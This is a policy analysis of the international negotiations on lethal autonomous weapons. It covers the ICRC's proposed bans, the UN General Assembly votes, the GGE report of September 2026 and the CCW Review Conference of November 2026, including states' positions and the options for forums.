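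These precedents apply only in part. The landmine ban followed years of documented injuries, and there is no comparable record for fully autonomous weapons. The laser ban covered a narrow type of weapon that armies could easily do without, whereas autonomy has many military uses and armies can add it to drones they already own. An inspector can recognise a mine, but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a person's command before firing.

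The ICRC's proposal addresses part of this problem by banning particular weapons and uses rather than the underlying technology, as the laser protocol did. That would protect other uses of autonomy, but it would not make inspection easier. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. They may be even more reluctant to give up a weapon that reacts faster than a person. The laser protocol is also a weak precedent for autonomous weapons already in service, which the June paper describes as "spreading fast". The precedent best fits anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which armed forces do not yet rely on.

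### Is existing law enough?

Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. Russia relies on the ordinary rules of attack and on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. According to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the US military academy's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, Russia believes each state should choose its own methods of human control. Yet the methods Russia lists include limits on target types, area, time and the number of strikes, and a way to switch the weapon off. These are close to the ICRC's own restrictions, so the disagreement is largely about whether other countries may hold a government to them.

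American officials object to fixed standards of control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out their view that the law already demands human judgement where it matters, and that the right amount depends on the weapon and the mission. A system defending against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. They also warn that fixed standards would put law-abiding forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. Türkiye took a similar view of the law in September 2026 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body where states discuss rules for these weapons. Its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL.

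The ICRC accepts much of this objection, saying that a rigorous weapons review should already lead a state to adopt many of the limits it proposes. But reviewers cannot assess a system whose behaviour they cannot anticipate, and they must start again if machine learning changes how it selects targets. Separate national reviews also cannot produce a common rule when governments read the law differently. Türkiye, for example, pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

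The ICRC also argues that a treaty should do more than repeat existing law. At the GGE's March 2026 session, it asked for a text that would also clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures for autonomous weapons (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). At the same session, Pakistan argued that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in IHL.

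The ICRC has the stronger argument on the need for clarity. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgement at that session, while the United States denied that the law requires one. But a treaty would settle the matter only for the states that joined it, and clearer rules would not stop a government willing to break them. The Lieber Institute's article on Russia notes that Russian operators in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones under real-time human control.

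### Does the ban on targeting people go too far?

The objection that existing law suffices is especially strong against this ban. Apart from the treaty rules on mines, IHL does not expressly prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets, and a significant risk of violations is not a certainty. If a government could show that such a weapon reliably recognises surrender and injury, it could argue that it should be free to use the weapon against soldiers in an area without civilians.

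The ICRC accepts that some of its proposals go beyond existing law, and says states should strengthen the law where necessary. Its position paper adds that weapons treaties have never been confined to weapons that are unlawful in every use. States have also banned weapons because the humanitarian risks outweighed their military value. The ICRC has argued more generally that IHL is "not a static body of law" and evolves with weapons, their consequences and society's ethical norms. Human Rights Watch also asked for this ban in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), arguing that the prohibitions then in the GGE's draft largely repeated existing law.

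These answers show that states may go further than existing law, but not that they must. The case for doing so depends partly on whether engineers could ever build a weapon that reliably recognises surrender, and partly on the moral argument Spoljaric made in Vienna.

### Questions outside the position paper

The lawyers set ethics aside to concentrate on IHL, although their final case for the ban on targeting people also calls such weapons ethically unacceptable. They also left out the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. They did not examine how a court would hold someone to account. The ICRC insists that people remain responsible, but a prosecutor might still struggle to prove what a commander could have foreseen, when activating a weapon, about a strike hours later.

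The position paper also does not cover policing, where the law is stricter. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat, but police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC cited this difference as another reason to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It warned that once such weapons exist, governments might use them in law enforcement, probably violating human rights law, and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them.

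## The treaty talks from the first UN vote to November 2026

After the 2023 appeal, states discussed autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York and at meetings of the CCW's 128 parties in Geneva. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, and a majority can pass a resolution, but a resolution does not oblige any state to accept a treaty. The CCW parties can write a protocol that binds the states that join it, but they decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol.

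### Four votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The full Assembly adopted each of the first three resolutions in the December after the committee's vote.

| Year | Resolution | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
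| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | Open consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | CCW parties should finish the GGE's draft |
| 2026 | Draft of 29 October | 163–5–9 | CCW parties should move to negotiations |

The United States voted for the first two texts but joined Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the third. The same five states opposed the 2026 draft and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

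In 2024, Guterres published the report that the first resolution had requested, in which he collected governments' views and repeated his 2026 deadline. Japan had told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. But it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and wanted the talks to stay in the CCW.

The consultations in May 2025 could cover subjects beyond the law of war. In her speech there, which the ICRC published, Spoljaric asked what would happen if police forces or armed groups acquired autonomous weapons. That December, the UN General Assembly called on the CCW parties in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) to complete the GGE's draft "with a view to future negotiations". It also acknowledged that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

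The 163 states that voted in favour in October 2026 asked the CCW parties to negotiate, and some of them strongly prefer that forum. These majorities therefore do not show that as many governments would negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

### A draft without the central ban

In 2023 the CCW parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as governments that rejected one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced the rolling text in 2024, and states revised it until September 2026.

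Support for negotiating on the basis of this text grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025, and a year later more than 70 states supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among them, a bare majority.

In its June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC asked states to strengthen the rolling text and then use it to launch negotiations on a new protocol. By August its priority was to protect what the text already contained. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC called the text "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, even though it lacked two of the ICRC's main demands. It did not ban targeting people, and the chair had removed a provision from earlier versions that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

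The ICRC proposed wording for both. Its first addition would have prohibited states from developing or using weapons designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of people triggers them, as well as any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second addition was a single condition on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS): "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature."

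Endorsing an incomplete draft made tactical sense, because insisting on the two additions first would have given opponents a reason to prolong the discussions instead of starting negotiations. But it also meant that supporters of a ban on targeting people would have to win it during the negotiations, where any state could refuse it.

### The renewed appeal of August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint call on 25 August 2026, six days before the session opened. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the moral line they had drawn in 2023 against machines autonomously targeting humans.

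In 2023 they asked states to finish a treaty by 2026. In the new appeal they set no deadline and asked that negotiations "begin now". They also named a forum for the first time, calling the Review Conference "the clearest path available". They did not mention machine learning, which removes the earlier overstatement about software that "writes itself" but also their only example of an unpredictable weapon.

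In 2026 the two leaders asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without listing them, which made their appeal even less specific than the one in 2023 about which weapons to ban. They were also more pessimistic about responsibility, warning that it could become harder to establish for errors, whereas in 2023 they had affirmed that people remain accountable under existing law. The broader wording suited a text meant to win support for starting talks. The ICRC's working paper set out what the treaty should contain.

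### What the experts adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. For the first time, states including the United States, Russia and China agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

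A United Nations transcript of the final day shows in den Bosch explaining that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A drone that usually flies under remote control can therefore fall within the description if it has an autonomous mode. He also said that a commander who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen a specific group of targets, but one who tells a weapon to find any tank has not, because the weapon still determines which tank to strike.

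The report calls for control and human judgement in the use of these weapons. It recommends limits on target types, duration, area and scale, as well as a way to deactivate the weapons where feasible. States also agreed that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

Delegates listed the substantial losses the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland regretted the removal of legal reviews for modified weapons, references to the role of ethics, and requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil said the report did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed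 late changes from "a few delegations", which it did not name.

Governments disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France said the report confirmed it, while Cuba said the text no longer reflected it. Both views are defensible, since the report still has prohibitions and regulations, but the prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. The final text contains neither of the ICRC's two bans. The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end", and said the GGE's job was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". It said the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

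### Why some governments resisted

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It also saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons, which it said could reduce harm. That is a reason to keep some of these weapons, but not to reject the ICRC's whole proposal, which would leave many of them legal. It is a stronger argument against the proposal's ban on targeting people.

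The United States said that on several subjects, including how existing law applies, the group "simply needs more time". In a paper of 4 November it argued for a non-binding document, which states could update as technology changes and apply without waiting for ratification. This is an advantage for technical guidance, such as how to test software, but it matters less for limits on targets, area and duration, which would not need rewriting whenever the software improves. Norway and Switzerland were open to combining binding rules with non-binding guidance, which would address much of the American concern.

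India wanted the GGE to continue its deliberations and let governments compare their national practices. Its ambassador said that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that any framework should not "impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use". India added that states "inhabit different security realities". A treaty limited to weapons would leave most civilian research alone. The security point is harder to answer, because a government that expects its rivals to stay outside a treaty has a reason to stay outside too.

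Türkiye's delegate was more categorical, saying on the GGE's last day that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three main proposals for what the GGE should do next.

| Proposal or decision | Document to produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
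| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | Instrument with its legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Before delegates could discuss any of them, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two years earlier, Russia had demanded restrictions on observers, forcing the parties to hold their annual meeting informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). A working paper for a meeting on a related protocol, issued only in Russian (United Nations, 2025), proposed that each non-state participant make one informal statement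 after states had finished discussing all substantive items. The CCW parties avoided a general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the Review Conference, but they negotiated anyway, partly behind closed doors. By the midpoint, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A government can favour such an instrument without accepting a particular mandate or deadline.

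The most detailed account of the last night is in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), a treaty advocate who relies partly on what delegates told him. According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, states had put all the mandate's operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, and had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

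On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up one element after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, first with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol and then without that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, under the latest text, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

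The official final document confirms the result but does not name the states that objected. 日本時事新聞 reports that the document instructs the GGE to write an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be, and to report to the CCW parties in 2028. The GGE must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

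Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but this is only partly true of the United States, which had asked for a longer timetable and a document that was non-binding from the start. The parties also endorsed the September elements and moved from collecting them to drafting an instrument. But the GGE must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still prevent it from recommending a binding protocol.

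### The Red Cross response

In a statement before the conference, Spoljaric had urged states to ensure that "the future of warfare is not handed over to machines". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on the third day of the conference, called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

When the conference ended, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It repeated its call for the two bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons, and cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. It also described the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. That support is evidence of what most governments want, but it was visible before the conference and did not change the outcome.

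On 24 November, three days after the talks ended, Spoljaric addressed a UN Security Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Her central demand was that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", which was broader than the treaty she had sought. The Council gave her a prominent audience but is unlikely to create new rules, because Russia and the United States can veto its resolutions.

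### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. States have done so before, with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Another route is the General Assembly, where a majority can convene treaty negotiations.

Singapore made the main argument against moving the talks to another forum. Its delegate said a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons did not join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks because separate forums could deepen divisions.

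However, military powers that take part in the CCW talks may still not accept the resulting rules. Each CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties to the CCW had joined the one on blinding lasers. The benefit of the CCW is that these powers are more likely to follow rules they helped write, but that benefit shrinks if they use their influence to remove the prohibitions.

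Panama raised a middle course, Article 8 of the CCW, which Stop Killer Robots had also identified as an option if consensus failed. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, can call a conference on a new protocol. This would prevent a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, but opponents could still insist that the conference adopt the protocol by consensus.

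For supporters of a treaty, the case for negotiating outside the CCW became stronger in November. The GGE can keep working until 2028, and states that want a treaty could use its agreed description of autonomous weapons in a separate one. They would lose some influence over the military powers but could write the two bans without those powers' permission. Before the conference, the ICRC was asking for a protocol to the CCW and had not publicly chosen this route.

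The military powers may also reach understandings among themselves. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that November. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, so other governments have no text to hold them to. The word "involved" is also as vague as "human involvement" in the 2023 appeal.
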